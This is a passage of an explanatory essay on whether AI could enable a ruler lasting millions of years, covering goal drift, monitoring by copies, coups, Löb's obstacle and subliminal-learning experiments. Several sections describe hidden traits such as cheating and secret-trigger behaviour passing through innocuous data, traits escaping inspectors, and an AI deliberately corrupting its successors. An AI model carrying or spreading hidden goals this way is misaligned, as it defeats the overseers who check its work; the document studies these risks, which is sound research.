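Even an AI that starts with the right goals has to learn about a changing world, and error correction doesn't protect it from changing its mind. It only ensures that the computer stores and processes information correctly, and correct processing of a new argument might still shift what the AI wants. This kind of internal failure may be a permanent ruler's greatest danger. The authors propose several precautions:

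- Restoring an earlier version. When a new kind of case comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original mind, tells it only what it needs to know and asks for a judgement. This copy has had no time to drift.
- Frequent resets. A system that does routine work goes back to a well-tested state before it has learned much.
- Supervision. Some jobs require long experience, so the institution can't keep resetting the system that does them. Less experienced copies watch over it and block anything that looks catastrophic.
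- Majority votes. Many copies with slightly different backgrounds judge the same case independently, and the institution follows the majority.

Votes are remarkably effective against random errors. If each copy is wrong in 1% of cases and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong this often:

| Number of copies | Majority is wrong about once in |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 cases |
| 3 | 3,400 cases |
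| 5 | 100,000 cases |
| 7 | 2.9 million cases |
| 9 | 82 million cases |

With five copies, the majority is wrong only if at least three make a mistake in the same case. Each additional pair of copies makes majority errors roughly thirty times rarer.

Voting doesn't help if all the copies share the same flaw. This is a serious limitation, because copies of one mind share nearly everything and would probably all make the same mistake if given the same facts in the same order. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest giving the copies different summaries of the case, with the arguments in different orders, and letting them discuss their disagreements. If the answer depends on the order of the arguments, that is a sign that something has gone wrong.

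This would catch some shared errors, but not those the original mind would make however the case was described. If such a blind spot misleads every copy in one case out of 1,000, the majority will be wrong at least that often, however many copies vote. At that rate, a ruler that made one major decision a year would get about a thousand wrong in a million years.

### Threats from outside

Toby Ord has estimated that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of wiping out humanity or permanently ruining civilisation. If that risk stayed constant, civilisation would have about a 37% chance of surviving such disasters for a million years and almost no chance of surviving them for ten million. To last longer, a dominant system would have to withstand natural disasters better than humans can.

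Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant system run by AI would survive natural disasters. Biological pathogens don't infect computers. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by throwing up dust, which can block the Sun for years and kill the plants that people and animals depend on. Machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust settled. A large enough object could melt the Earth's surface, but the biggest asteroid of the last 100 million years, the one that killed the dinosaurs, came nowhere near that.

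The ageing Sun is a longer-term threat. It will kill off complex life on Earth in one to two billion years and will probably swallow the planet in seven or eight billion. The institution could avoid this by moving to a few neighbouring solar systems, close enough for messages to travel between them in a few years. If it spread across the galaxy, it could no longer supervise its distant colonies, so it would have to give them all the same goals and a fixed procedure for settling disputes. A colony whose goals changed anyway could become a rival.

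The authors assume that the institution already has "uncontested military and economic dominance", so rival states are no danger at the start and it only has to stop an equal from emerging. Much of the argument depends on this assumption, and reaching that position may well be harder than keeping it.

Rebels would also find a machine regime harder to overthrow than a human one. If loyal AI systems did all the essential work, a general strike would achieve nothing, so rebels would have to do active damage without getting caught.

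In the extreme case, the institution could assign a human-level AI to watch each person all the time. Finnveden and colleagues put the rent for enough computing power to match a human brain at about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching everyone would cost several times the world's annual economic output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After twenty years of such declines, watching one person would cost about $2,400 a year at the slowest rate and about $1 at the fastest.

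According to the paper, a ruler probably wouldn't have to go so far. It would need to keep people from building weapons that could threaten it and from leaving for space it didn't control, and it might need to suppress a few ideas or technologies. Machines would be harder to watch than people, since a human-level guard might not understand what a smarter AI was doing, so the ruler might have to ban any AI better than its own. The paper's greatest uncertainty is about computer security. If one system ran everything, a single successful hack could cause trouble worldwide, which is less likely when power is spread out.

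The claim has three exceptions. The institution might encounter an alien civilisation that is already stronger when they first meet, usable energy will eventually run out, and some physical event might affect the entire universe.

### Why earlier regimes ended

Plenty of emperors and dictators would have liked their rule to last for ever, and all of them failed. Finnveden and colleagues argue that this is only weak evidence about AI, because AI could remove the usual causes of failure:

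| Cause of change | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Military defeat ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years | A world government |
| Ageing and death | The Soviet government killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died | AI rulers, or medicine that stops ageing |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | A lead so large that no invention could overturn it |
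| Coups and revolutions | Mutinous soldiers helped to bring down the Tsar in 1917 | Loyal AI soldiers and officials |

The economist Bryan Caplan examined the most controlling regimes of the twentieth century in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks. He published extracts on the economics website Econlib (2005). The Nazis fell because they lost a war, and in the Soviet Union and China the worst period ended when Stalin and Mao died and less ruthless leaders took over. Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes are short-lived by nature or the world has just been lucky. If it was luck, future dictators could learn from these failures.

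Caplan concluded that such regimes can last only if their successors still believe in the system. But as long as freer countries exist, a regime that cuts itself off falls behind them, and one that stays in contact exposes its future leaders to demoralising influences. Party members in the Soviet Union could see that people in the West were richer and happier, and many lost faith. Caplan therefore saw great danger in any technology that "helps solve the problem of succession" and in any movement towards world government.

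A dominant AI institution would never need a successor, or could make one by copying itself, and its members would have no freer country to envy. On Caplan's analysis, it would avoid both of the problems that ended the totalitarian regimes of the last century.

Other evidence suggests that death matters less. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Both findings can be right, because most dictators lose power well before they would die of old age, so ending ageing would change little for them. Stalin and Mao had eliminated nearly every other threat, and only death removed them. A dominant institution would resemble their regimes more than the average dictatorship.

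Tim Worstall, a reader of Caplan's post, pointed out that some states with little outside pressure have lasted far longer, as Egypt did for thousands of years. But Egypt's ruling dynasties changed repeatedly in that time, and foreigners conquered it more than once. Even the longest human examples are hundreds of times too short to show that anything could rule for a million years.

### Hanson and Karnofsky

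If AI removed death, disloyalty and natural disasters, competition would be the main remaining source of change. Robin Hanson and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed this in 2021. Karnofsky had written about "digital people", meaning human minds that run on computers. Whoever controlled the computers could program these people's virtual world to reset whenever something forbidden, such as a change of ruler, was about to happen. He thought such a society might stay the same for tens of billions of years.

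Hanson, in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* (2021), objected that it would be ruinously expensive for a government to replace digital people with copies from several generations ago. He expects digital people to do nearly all the work, including maintaining their own computers, and the old copies would not know how to do the current jobs. Spies and censorship also cost money, and societies that spend less on them would get ahead.

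Even a small disadvantage would be decisive in the long run. If two societies start at the same size, and one grows by 3% a year while the other grows by 2% because it spends so much on control, the first will be 2.7 times as large after a century and about 130 times as large after five centuries. Japan is a milder historical example. It almost completely gave up guns while it was isolated, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

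A reply under Hanson's post, apparently by Karnofsky, suggested a less wasteful reset, which would restore people's minds but keep useful written information such as research results. It would still erase the practical skills that people had only in their heads, which Hanson was worried about losing.

Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, published that November, conceded that technology might not eliminate competition, but gave three reasons why competition might end anyway:

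- The first country or company to automate research could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months and then take over.
- The great powers might divide up the galaxy and agree to leave each other alone.
- Settlements in space might turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack.

The first reason depends on rapid acceleration, which the growth models allow but cannot establish. The other two could lead to lock-in without a single ruler, because each power could prevent change in its own part of the galaxy. Karnofsky thought continued competition might also produce a predictable future, in which the most aggressive and hardest-working beings took over most of the galaxy. He described his thinking on lock-in as under-developed and was far from confident in it.

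The two men disagree less than it seems. Hanson also worries about totalitarian control where a world government has no competitors, or where defence is so easy that competitors don't matter. Both accept that a ruler could safely stop society from changing if it had no rivals, but probably not if it had serious ones. They mainly disagree about how likely rivals are to disappear.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022), a review of the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson also objected that immortality doesn't keep an agent's values stable. He noted that companies, cities and nations can in principle last for ever, yet their values change a great deal, and that software "consistently rots" even though it doesn't age.

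The comparison with companies and nations is not very convincing, because their members die, leave and disagree, while an AI institution could restore the same members indefinitely. The point about software is better, because old programs usually stop working when the systems around them change, even if every digit of the program is intact. Error correction doesn't prevent this. A ruler could either keep adapting its systems, which gives their goals chances to drift, or keep its surroundings from changing.

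### Whether anyone would build it

Lock-in becomes more likely over time. If a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state that it can't leave, it will almost certainly do so eventually. With a chance of 0.1% a year, the probability is 63% after a thousand years and over 99% after five thousand. Karnofsky makes the same point about governments, arguing that a society has to keep rejecting lock-in to avoid it but may only have to accept it once. The argument assumes that a permanent state exists and that the yearly chance doesn't fall towards zero. People could lower that chance by banning permanent regimes, but a ban that worked for ever would also be a kind of lock-in.

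People who aren't tyrants might also want stability. Finnveden and colleagues mention people who want to guarantee basic rights or prevent anyone from ever using a weapon that could end civilisation. Countries that distrusted each other could jointly build an AI to enforce a compromise, a more serious version of Good's summit between the American and Russian machines. Fear might be the most common motive. If AI packed decades of wars and upheavals into a single year, people might demand much more stability to survive for a normal lifetime, and extending it further might then take little extra effort.

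Caplan, one of the few people to have given a number, wrote on Econlib (2008) that there is a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He warned that people who turn to world government to prevent other catastrophes could bring this one about. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours also judges such outcomes not "particularly likely", because a regime would have to overcome serious technical problems as well as resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world.

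Caplan's 5% estimate is a judgement, and it covers only a thousand years. If a regime had an even chance of surviving each thousand years, its chance of surviving a million would be one half to the power of a thousand, which is practically zero. The estimate would be relevant to million-year rule only if a regime that had survived a thousand years had also become much less likely to fall.

### Threats that nobody can prevent

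*Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), a post on the blog Technically Exists, argues that probably nothing can prevent every threat to itself, which Bostrom's definition requires of a singleton. A universal inevitable threat, in the post's terms, is one that would destroy every possible agency no matter what it did. Candidates include:

- the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy is left to run a computer or a brain
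- a "Big Rip", in which the expansion of space tears all matter apart
- a "Big Crunch", in which the universe collapses
- the exhaustion of some other essential resource
- vacuum decay, in which a bubble with different physics spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches

If any of these happens, no ruler can last forever, and nothing fully meets Bostrom's definition. This is a good objection to the word "permanent" but not to the claim about millions of years. Heat death is much further away than even the trillions of years Finnveden and colleagues consider, and they say standard cosmology doesn't predict a Big Rip.

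Over unlimited time, even a tiny risk is bound to come true if it stays the same. A regime with a 10% risk of collapse in every century, for example, has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting ten thousand years. But a ruler could keep reducing its risks. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might at first be secure enough to last for a few decades, then use that time to make itself secure for centuries, and so on. If the risk were 10% in the first century and halved in every century after that, the regime would have about an 81% chance of never collapsing. A ruler could reduce the risk of rebellion or sabotage in this way, but not the risk of vacuum decay, which would be the same in every century.

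## Dangers from inside the controlling system

If a ruler has no rivals and can survive natural disasters, the remaining dangers are internal. They are of two kinds:

- The ruler could lose power. One of its own parts, copies or successors might overthrow it or change its goals.
- The ruler could make a terrible mistake and stay in power, with nobody outside who could correct it.

Losing power is a problem for the ruler, but a change at the top might even help the population, as Stalin's death did. Uncorrected mistakes are a problem for everyone under the ruler. Measures against one of these dangers can make the other worse. For example, if every AI soldier and official obeyed perfectly, no coup could succeed, but nobody would refuse a disastrous order either.

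A single ruler can be more dangerous than the governments it replaces even if it makes mistakes no more often, because a ruined world has no neighbours to help it recover. Suppose that any government has a 1% chance per century of adopting a ruinous policy. If the world consists of a hundred equally large countries that decide independently, then on average one country is ruined each century, and 1% of the world's people suffer. Under a single world government, there is a 1% chance each century that everybody suffers, so the average share of people who suffer is still 1%. Over a hundred centuries, the chance that the world government ruins everybody at least once is 63%.

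### Tivy's case against singletons

Wolf Tivy, whose picture of an independent AGI came up earlier, thinks that no singleton could hold together. In Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), he argues as follows:

1. Minds and states are united only while they act against outside resistance, and they soon lose their unity without it.
2. A successful ruler changes the world so much that its own values stop making sense.
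3. A ruler needs specialised parts, and these acquire conflicting interests.
4. With no outside enemy to make them cooperate, the parts compete and sometimes go to war, which destroys any values that don't help to win it.
5. Mathematics suggests that no reasoning system can fully understand itself, so better design can't solve the problem.

"Taking over the world is fatal," he concludes.

The claim about outside resistance is the weakest. The Tokugawa shoguns ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868, mostly in isolation and without a serious foreign enemy, and the country was largely at peace for more than two centuries. Their regime fell fifteen years after the American fleet arrived in 1853, so outside pressure seems to have broken its unity. The cells of a human body don't need an enemy to cooperate either. They carry nearly the same genes, and most of them can pass those genes on only by keeping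 the body alive. Copying errors can still produce cells that multiply at the body's expense, as happens in cancer.

The claim about values is stronger. Tivy thinks liberty, for example, was a clear idea in eighteenth-century America but has become ambiguous, partly because it succeeded. Rapid progress through AI could make every value a ruler started with ambiguous in the same way. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues also worry that learning could shift an AI's goals. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, but they have no argument that rules out every possible source of drift.

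One proposed precaution shows how the ruling institution's interests can differ from those of its subjects. If some dilemma makes the institution's AI systems doubt its principles, the institution could stop them from thinking about such dilemmas and settle each one with a mediocre answer. This would make the institution's goals safer, but the population would have to live with those answers.

Tivy's claim about factions depends on what goals the system's parts have. He imagines a superintelligence that can't tell in advance whether industrial machinery or self-replicating nanotechnology is better, so it has to build both, and the two systems then compete for space and resources. In human governments, such disputes get worse because officials also want promotions and bigger budgets. Copies of one AI might have no such private interests, but only if their goal is about the world rather than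 about whichever copy holds it. If two copies both want the Earth to have as many trees as possible, they may disagree about where to plant them, but neither gains by winning the argument when it is wrong. If each copy instead wants its own reward counter to go up, every new copy is a rival to the others.

A ruler would also need parts that aren't copies of itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of unsolved problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, describes an agent that wants to save the world and creates a helper that only wants to make money. The helper may then propose plans that look profitable but would destroy the world to make more money. An agent can also create such a helper by accident. If it searches through a huge number of possible programs for one that solves its problem, it may find one that has goals of its own and would therefore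 have a reason to look loyal.

Internal conflict is likely given these arguments, but it need not be fatal. Rival ministries and military services have existed inside stable states for centuries. To show that every singleton falls apart, Tivy would need to show that no ruler can keep internal quarrels from becoming wars, and he mostly infers this from human history.

Even if his conclusion were right, it would be little comfort, because people could easily die in a war between the parts of a superhuman ruler. He expects AGI, if it works, to cause human extinction whether or not any one system stays in control, and he suggests slowing the growth of computing power.

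### Why a smarter successor is hard to trust

Tivy's mathematical point comes from research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky and others looked for AI designs whose goals would provably survive self-improvement. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, describes the main difficulty. According to LessWrong's *tiling agents* page, an agent "tiles" when it makes a similar or slightly better version of itself, which then does the same.

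The difficulty arises in this way:

1. A very cautious agent acts only when it can prove that the action is safe.
2. It wants to build a smarter successor, but it can't check all the successor's future actions in advance. If it could work them out itself, it would hardly need the successor.
3. It therefore needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves to be safe really is safe.
4. If the successor reasons by the same rules, the agent has to use those rules to guarantee that the rules themselves are reliable.
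5. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this impossible for any consistent system of rules that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic.

Suppose we use the rules to prove that bridges are safe. By Löb's theorem, we can use them to prove "if the rules prove this bridge safe, then it is safe" only for a bridge that they already let us prove safe. If we could prove that statement for every bridge, we could also prove every bridge safe, including unsafe ones.

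The agent can still approve a successor that uses weaker rules. But if the agent's rules had a strength of 10, it could approve only a successor with a strength of 9, which could approve only one with a strength of 8, and the tenth successor's rules would have a strength of 0. Each machine might be faster and better informed than the one before, but it would be able to prove less.

Researchers have found partial ways around this problem. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed endless sequences of agents in which each can justify starting the next and none falls below a fixed strength. Mathematician Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act, or restricting which parts of its own program a machine may rewrite. The drawback is that the less capable machine still has to make the decisions.

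*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds this problem in the standard logics of knowledge and belief that underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy, and offers two logics that avoid it. Demski's later *Understanding Trust* treats an AI's trust in its successor as one case of trust between agents generally.

Some newer results don't require complete proof but assume that an agent knows exactly what its future self will consider the best action. *Tiling Without Omniscience* examines what happens when this knowledge is slightly wrong. If the agent can be wrong by 0.01 on its own scale of value, for example, the theorem no longer rules out changes to itself that look up to 0.01 better than staying as it is. To close this gap, the error would have to shrink towards zero as the agent learned.

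Reasoning about oneself can also produce simple mistakes. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill by looking for proofs about what each choice would bring. Given enough time, it finds a valid proof that taking the ten would bring it nothing, so it takes the five. The proof is valid because the program does take the five, which makes "the program takes the ten" false, and in logic a false statement implies anything. Thinking for longer doesn't correct the mistake. A ruler with a fault like this would never try the better option and so would never find out that it was wrong, whereas in a world with several governments, another government might try it.

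Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about itself, but a system can be stable without such a proof. People hire assistants without proving anything about them, and an AI could test its successor instead of demanding a proof. The failure of one institute's research programme is also only weak evidence that a solution is impossible. But testing would leave a small risk at each replacement, and small risks add up, as they do with natural disasters. If a ruler replaced itself once a century and each successor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of having the wrong goals, the chance of a million years without a bad successor would again be about 37%.

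A ruler could avoid this risk by copying itself exactly and giving up on improvement. A system that is still improving itself can't avoid it this way, because it improves by building smarter successors. The successor problem is therefore most serious during the rise to power, when competition leaves the least time for testing.

### How human rulers and states have fallen

Insiders have been the greatest danger to human dictators. The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), examined how authoritarian leaders lost power after the Second World War. These are the figures for the 303 leaders who lost it by unconstitutional means and for whom he could clearly establish how:

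| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by government insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The figures leave out leaders who died naturally in office or left it under their country's rules, so they don't mean that insiders removed 68% of all dictators. They also count leaders rather than regimes, and one general often replaces another and governs in much the same way.

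These cases are some evidence against Tivy's claim that outside resistance keeps a state united. All these leaders had foreign rivals, and insiders still removed most of them. A proper test would compare them with rulers who had no foreign rivals, but no such rulers existed.

*AGI and Lock-in* distinguishes rebellions that a regime's essential supporters join or allow from those that succeed despite their resistance. Most of Svolik's cases depended on these supporters, whom a ruler could replace with AI. But AI systems would then hold all the positions from which people used to launch coups, so the ruler's hold on power would depend on whether those systems really shared the ruler's goals.

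Copies of one AI would also tend to be loyal or disloyal together. If each of a hundred human generals has an independent 5% chance of being disloyal, about five will be, and there is practically no chance that more than half will be. If the generals are a hundred copies of one AI, there is a 5% chance that all of them are disloyal. Human plotters have to recruit each other and risk betrayal every time, whereas identical copies might reach the same decision without exchanging a message. A ruler that relied on copies would probably face far fewer coups than a human dictator but be much less likely to survive one.

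Whole states are a better comparison for a ruler that replaces its own leaders. In *The Vulnerability of Aging States* (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues used survival analysis to estimate how the risk of ending changed with age in more than 300 premodern states. The risk rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off. They suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, rising inequality and institutions that extract wealth from the population as possible causes, but lifespans alone can't show which of these mattered.

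A risk that levels off still rules out very long lifespans. If it settled at, say, 1 in 200 per year, practically no state would last five thousand years. An institution that became permanent by slowly making itself more secure, as Finnveden and colleagues imagine, would need a risk that kept falling with age. The average premodern state's risk did not follow this pattern. The rise in risk during the early centuries is also more striking than it looks, because the fragile states in any mixed group disappear first, which by itself would make the average risk fall.

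The data don't separate internal from external causes, because a state that has grown weak is also easier to conquer. Not all the suggested causes apply to software. Machines without private interests wouldn't become corrupt officials, but a system that added new programs for centuries could become too complicated for any part of it to understand. The human record is therefore good evidence that age alone doesn't make a ruler secure, but we can't use it to reliably estimate how long an AI ruler would last.

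### Traits that pass from one AI to another

Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could let a single unaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, deliberately corrupt all later ones. Its bad goals would have to pass from one system to the next without anyone noticing. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that traits can pass through training data that looks harmless.

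In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered and named the effect. They told a language model, the "teacher", that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and used the lists to train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model. The lists never mentioned owls, but the student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies passed through number lists in the same way.

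The explanation lies in a model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. Suppose a small change in the weights makes the teacher love owls. A student that starts from the same weights and learns to imitate the teacher, even on an unrelated task, tends to change its own weights in a similar direction. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a theorem by Cloud and colleagues as guaranteeing this transfer whatever the training data, provided that both models start out the same and the training steps are small enough. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the theorem more cautiously, as showing that a small enough step cannot move the student further from the teacher.

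More complicated traits can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a teacher so that it cheated in a chess environment where the only way to win was to tamper with the game. They then trained students on 100,000 number lists the teacher had generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that had not learned to cheat. The 58.3% figure is an average over three students with only 64 games each, but all three did so in at least half of their games.

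In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever the question included a woman's name. Students trained only on the teacher's numbers did this for 23.5% of such questions and never for questions with a man's name or no name. This behavior is a harmless stand-in for a secret loyalty, which would also stay hidden until something triggered it.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, studied harmful behaviour directly. They trained teachers to give bad answers in a narrow field, such as medical advice, until an average of 83.3% of their answers on a set of test questions were misaligned. For the original Llama model, the figure was 6.7%. Students of these teachers gave the following shares of misaligned answers:

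| What the student learned from | General questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| The teacher's ratings of the student's own answers | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| The teacher's probabilities for every possible next word | 71.5% | 31.8% |

For the general questions, another model had removed misaligned answers from the teacher's text before training. The middle row is the most surprising because those students trained only on text they had written themselves, and the teacher only rated how likely each word was. Checking the data for harmful content would not be enough, because the teacher can pass on its traits through its ratings.

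### When the transfer fails

All these students remained below their teachers, and in many other experiments the trait did not pass at all. Several conditions matter:

- *The same starting model.* *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the effect does not appear when teacher and student come from different original models. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters and then trained students on its answers to unrelated questions. Students from the same model improved from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%, but a student from another model family scored 9.5%, about the same as before.
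- *A particular kind of training.* Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect only with LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it was weak when the add-on was too small or too large.
- *The same context.* A preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the student answered under the same standing instructions as in training. Under different instructions, it was at most 19.9%.
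- *Enough of the right information.* With only the teacher's chosen numbers and not its probabilities, the French-speaking trait needed a dataset 50 times as large and still came out weaker.

A model that shows no effect under one set of conditions can still be affected under others. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1 with number lists, but Askin and colleagues transferred misalignment between Llama 3.1 models with ordinary questions. Using different starting models may not fully prevent transfer either. Vo and colleagues cite work by Aden-Ali and co-authors in which ordinary language, unlike numbers, carried a trait from one type of model to another.

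The most important condition for subliminal learning is that both models start from the same weights. AI companies meet this condition when they update an existing model or train several versions of one, but not when they train a new model from scratch. Subliminal learning is therefore a more plausible danger between versions of the same model than between one generation of models and the next. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that complex traits can pass between models, but do not establish how much this matters in commercial training.

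### From one model to all its successors

Ord worries about a whole line of descendants. Vo and colleagues built such lines by training a student on numbers that an owl-loving teacher generated, then training each new student on the previous student's numbers, for ten generations. The owl-loving teachers mentioned owls in every answer about animals. Students did so in 55.6% of answers in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. After the first generation, the trait lost about a tenth of its strength per generation on average, and the decline slowed over time. Ten generations are too few to show whether the trait would eventually vanish.

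The experiment had only three lines, and the researchers chose two of the teachers because most of their output passed the filter that removed words. In another line, the teacher wrote mostly words instead of numbers, so the filter let little of its output through to the students, and the trait died out at once.

The trait could also be present without appearing in the students' answers. When the researchers removed the model's standard instructions, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, so an inspector who tested their answers only in that setting would have found nothing wrong. But measurements of their internal activity still showed a shift in the teachers' direction on every question. When the researchers added one of these shifts to the original model, it began to mention owls, even without the standard instructions.

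The fading of the owl trait doesn't limit what a deliberate saboteur could do, because these models weren't trying to pass anything on. An AI trying to corrupt its successors could choose their training data, write the training code and recreate the conditions for passing on a trait in every generation. If people had stopped checking its work, it wouldn't even need subliminal learning.

A line of models can also become unsafe even if the earliest one was safe. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, repeatedly trained safe models to reproduce the answers they gave when they received a harmless extra remark. The models' values drifted without an attacker or any harmful feedback. In the worst cases, the share of harmful requests they obeyed rose from 26% to 94% for one model and from 31% to 97% for another, although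 their performance on mathematics did not suffer. Randomly chosen harmless questions didn't have this effect, so retraining a model on its own output is not always dangerous.

Ordinary performance tests would miss many of these changes. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* contrasts subliminal learning, which may leave a model working as well as before, with model collapse, in which models trained on AI-generated data get worse over several rounds. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a more specialised check, which trains copies of the same original model on separate datasets from one teacher and looks for what the resulting weight changes have in common, since a hidden trait should appear in all of them.

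Repairing a misaligned model may be easier than corrupting a good one. When Askin and colleagues gave misaligned students a well-behaved teacher, the students' behaviour returned almost to that of the original model, whereas bad teachers had only partly corrupted good students. The researchers suspect this is because the models had already gone through extensive safety training. But repair requires somebody to notice the problem and still have a trustworthy teacher. As long as several companies train their own models, such a teacher probably exists. A ruler that had built every system from a single original model might have only old copies left to use, and those wouldn't help if the original already had the fault.

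The ruler could keep several separately trained families of AI and let them inspect each other. They would be less likely than uniform copies to share a hidden fault, but also less likely to share exactly the same goals, and could turn into the factions Tivy predicts. A ruler that mainly feared losing power would therefore have a reason to prefer uniform copies. The people it ruled would probably be safer with several families that could block each other's decisions.

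## What the silent sky says about self-improving AI

If other planets have civilisations, and AI often leads to a ruler that lasts for millions of years, some of those civilisations have probably built such rulers already. A few might have spread far enough for astronomers to notice, but astronomers have found no sign of anybody. That absence is the only evidence about advanced AI from beyond Earth, and it is hard to interpret because the sky would look the same if nobody else had ever existed.

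### The great filter

In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) started from how dead the universe looks. Ordinary physics explains the behaviour of nearby stars and distant galaxies very well, and nobody has taken Jupiter apart or rebuilt the asteroid belt.

Hanson found this surprising because he expected advanced life to spread. Life on Earth has filled every niche it could reach. A few willing colonists would be enough to start spreading into space. Imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, but competing peoples in Europe explored instead. Even people who spent their lives in virtual reality would eventually want more matter and energy for their computers. Hanson gave humanity's descendants a better than one-in-a-thousand chance of starting to colonise the universe within a million years, which is a short time in a galaxy about ten billion years old.

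He listed nine steps from dead matter to visible colonisation:

1. a suitable star system
2. molecules that reproduce, such as RNA
3. simple single cells
4. complex single cells
5. sexual reproduction
6. organisms with many cells
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. a civilisation like ours
9. an explosion of colonisation

As far as we can see, none of the billion trillion stars in our past has produced step 9. At least one step must therefore be extremely unlikely, or several must be fairly unlikely. Hanson calls this whole obstacle the great filter. For example, if eleven independent steps each had a 1% chance, only one star in 10²² would get through, so a universe with 10²¹ stars would probably contain no colonisers.

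The hard steps may lie behind us, in which case humans have been very lucky and may still have a great future. If they lie ahead, nearly every civilisation that reaches our stage then fails to expand. Hanson thinks finding aliens would be bad news, because it would suggest that our stage is easier to reach and that the remaining steps must therefore be harder.

Even if only a small part of the filter lies ahead of us, our chances of colonising space are poor. In his 2010 Overcoming Bias post *Beware Future Filters*, Hanson counted more than 10²⁰ stars, so the filter must cut the odds by at least 20 factors of ten. If two of those 20 lie ahead, humanity has a 1% chance of ever starting a visible wave of colonisation. If all of them do, the chance is 1 in 10²⁰. Hanson had already called that prospect terrifying in a 1996 email, *Re: The Great Filter*, to someone who suspected that the filter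 might involve AI.

Earth's history doesn't show which steps were hard. Hanson explains this by imagining someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. On average, the locks would take 36 seconds, 6 minutes, 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours, so the lock-picker nearly always runs out of time. But in the rare cases when all five open within the hour, the last three take about 12, 14 and 14 minutes, so a successful lock-picker could hardly tell that the fifth lock is a hundred times harder than the third. Similarly, life's fairly early appearance on Earth doesn't prove that life starts easily, because no observers evolved on planets where it started too late.

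Biologists still disagree about how improbable the past steps were. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) conjectures that the two great obstacles were the genetic code and symbolic language, because in each case a code and the machinery for reading it had to arise together. The paper also describes a rival account by Mills and co-authors, in which no step was intrinsically improbable and complex life appeared when the environment allowed it. If that account is right, much more of the filter probably lies ahead.

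### AI as the filter

The astronomer Michael Garrett argues in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) that AI improves much faster than space travel, so a civilisation will have dangerous AI while it still lives on one planet. AI weapons might start a nuclear war, or a superintelligence might release a deadly virus. A civilisation living on several planets could survive a disaster on one of them, but settling those planets would take many decades or even centuries. Garrett concludes that technical civilisations typically last only 100 to 200 years.

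He then estimates how many we should expect to find. The number of civilisations in our galaxy at any time is the rate at which they appear multiplied by how long they last. In the same way, if one guest arrives at a hotel every night and each stays for three nights, the hotel has three guests at a time.

For the rate, Garrett uses a simplified version of the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate of star formation by the chance of each step towards a technical civilisation. Astronomical evidence suggests that about one planet suitable for life forms every ten years. Garrett makes the optimistic assumption that one in ten of these goes on to develop life, intelligence and technology, so a new civilisation appears once a century:

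| How long each civilisation lasts | Civilisations in our galaxy at one time |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 |
| 200 years | 2 |
| 10,000 years | 100 |
| 1 million years | 10,000 |

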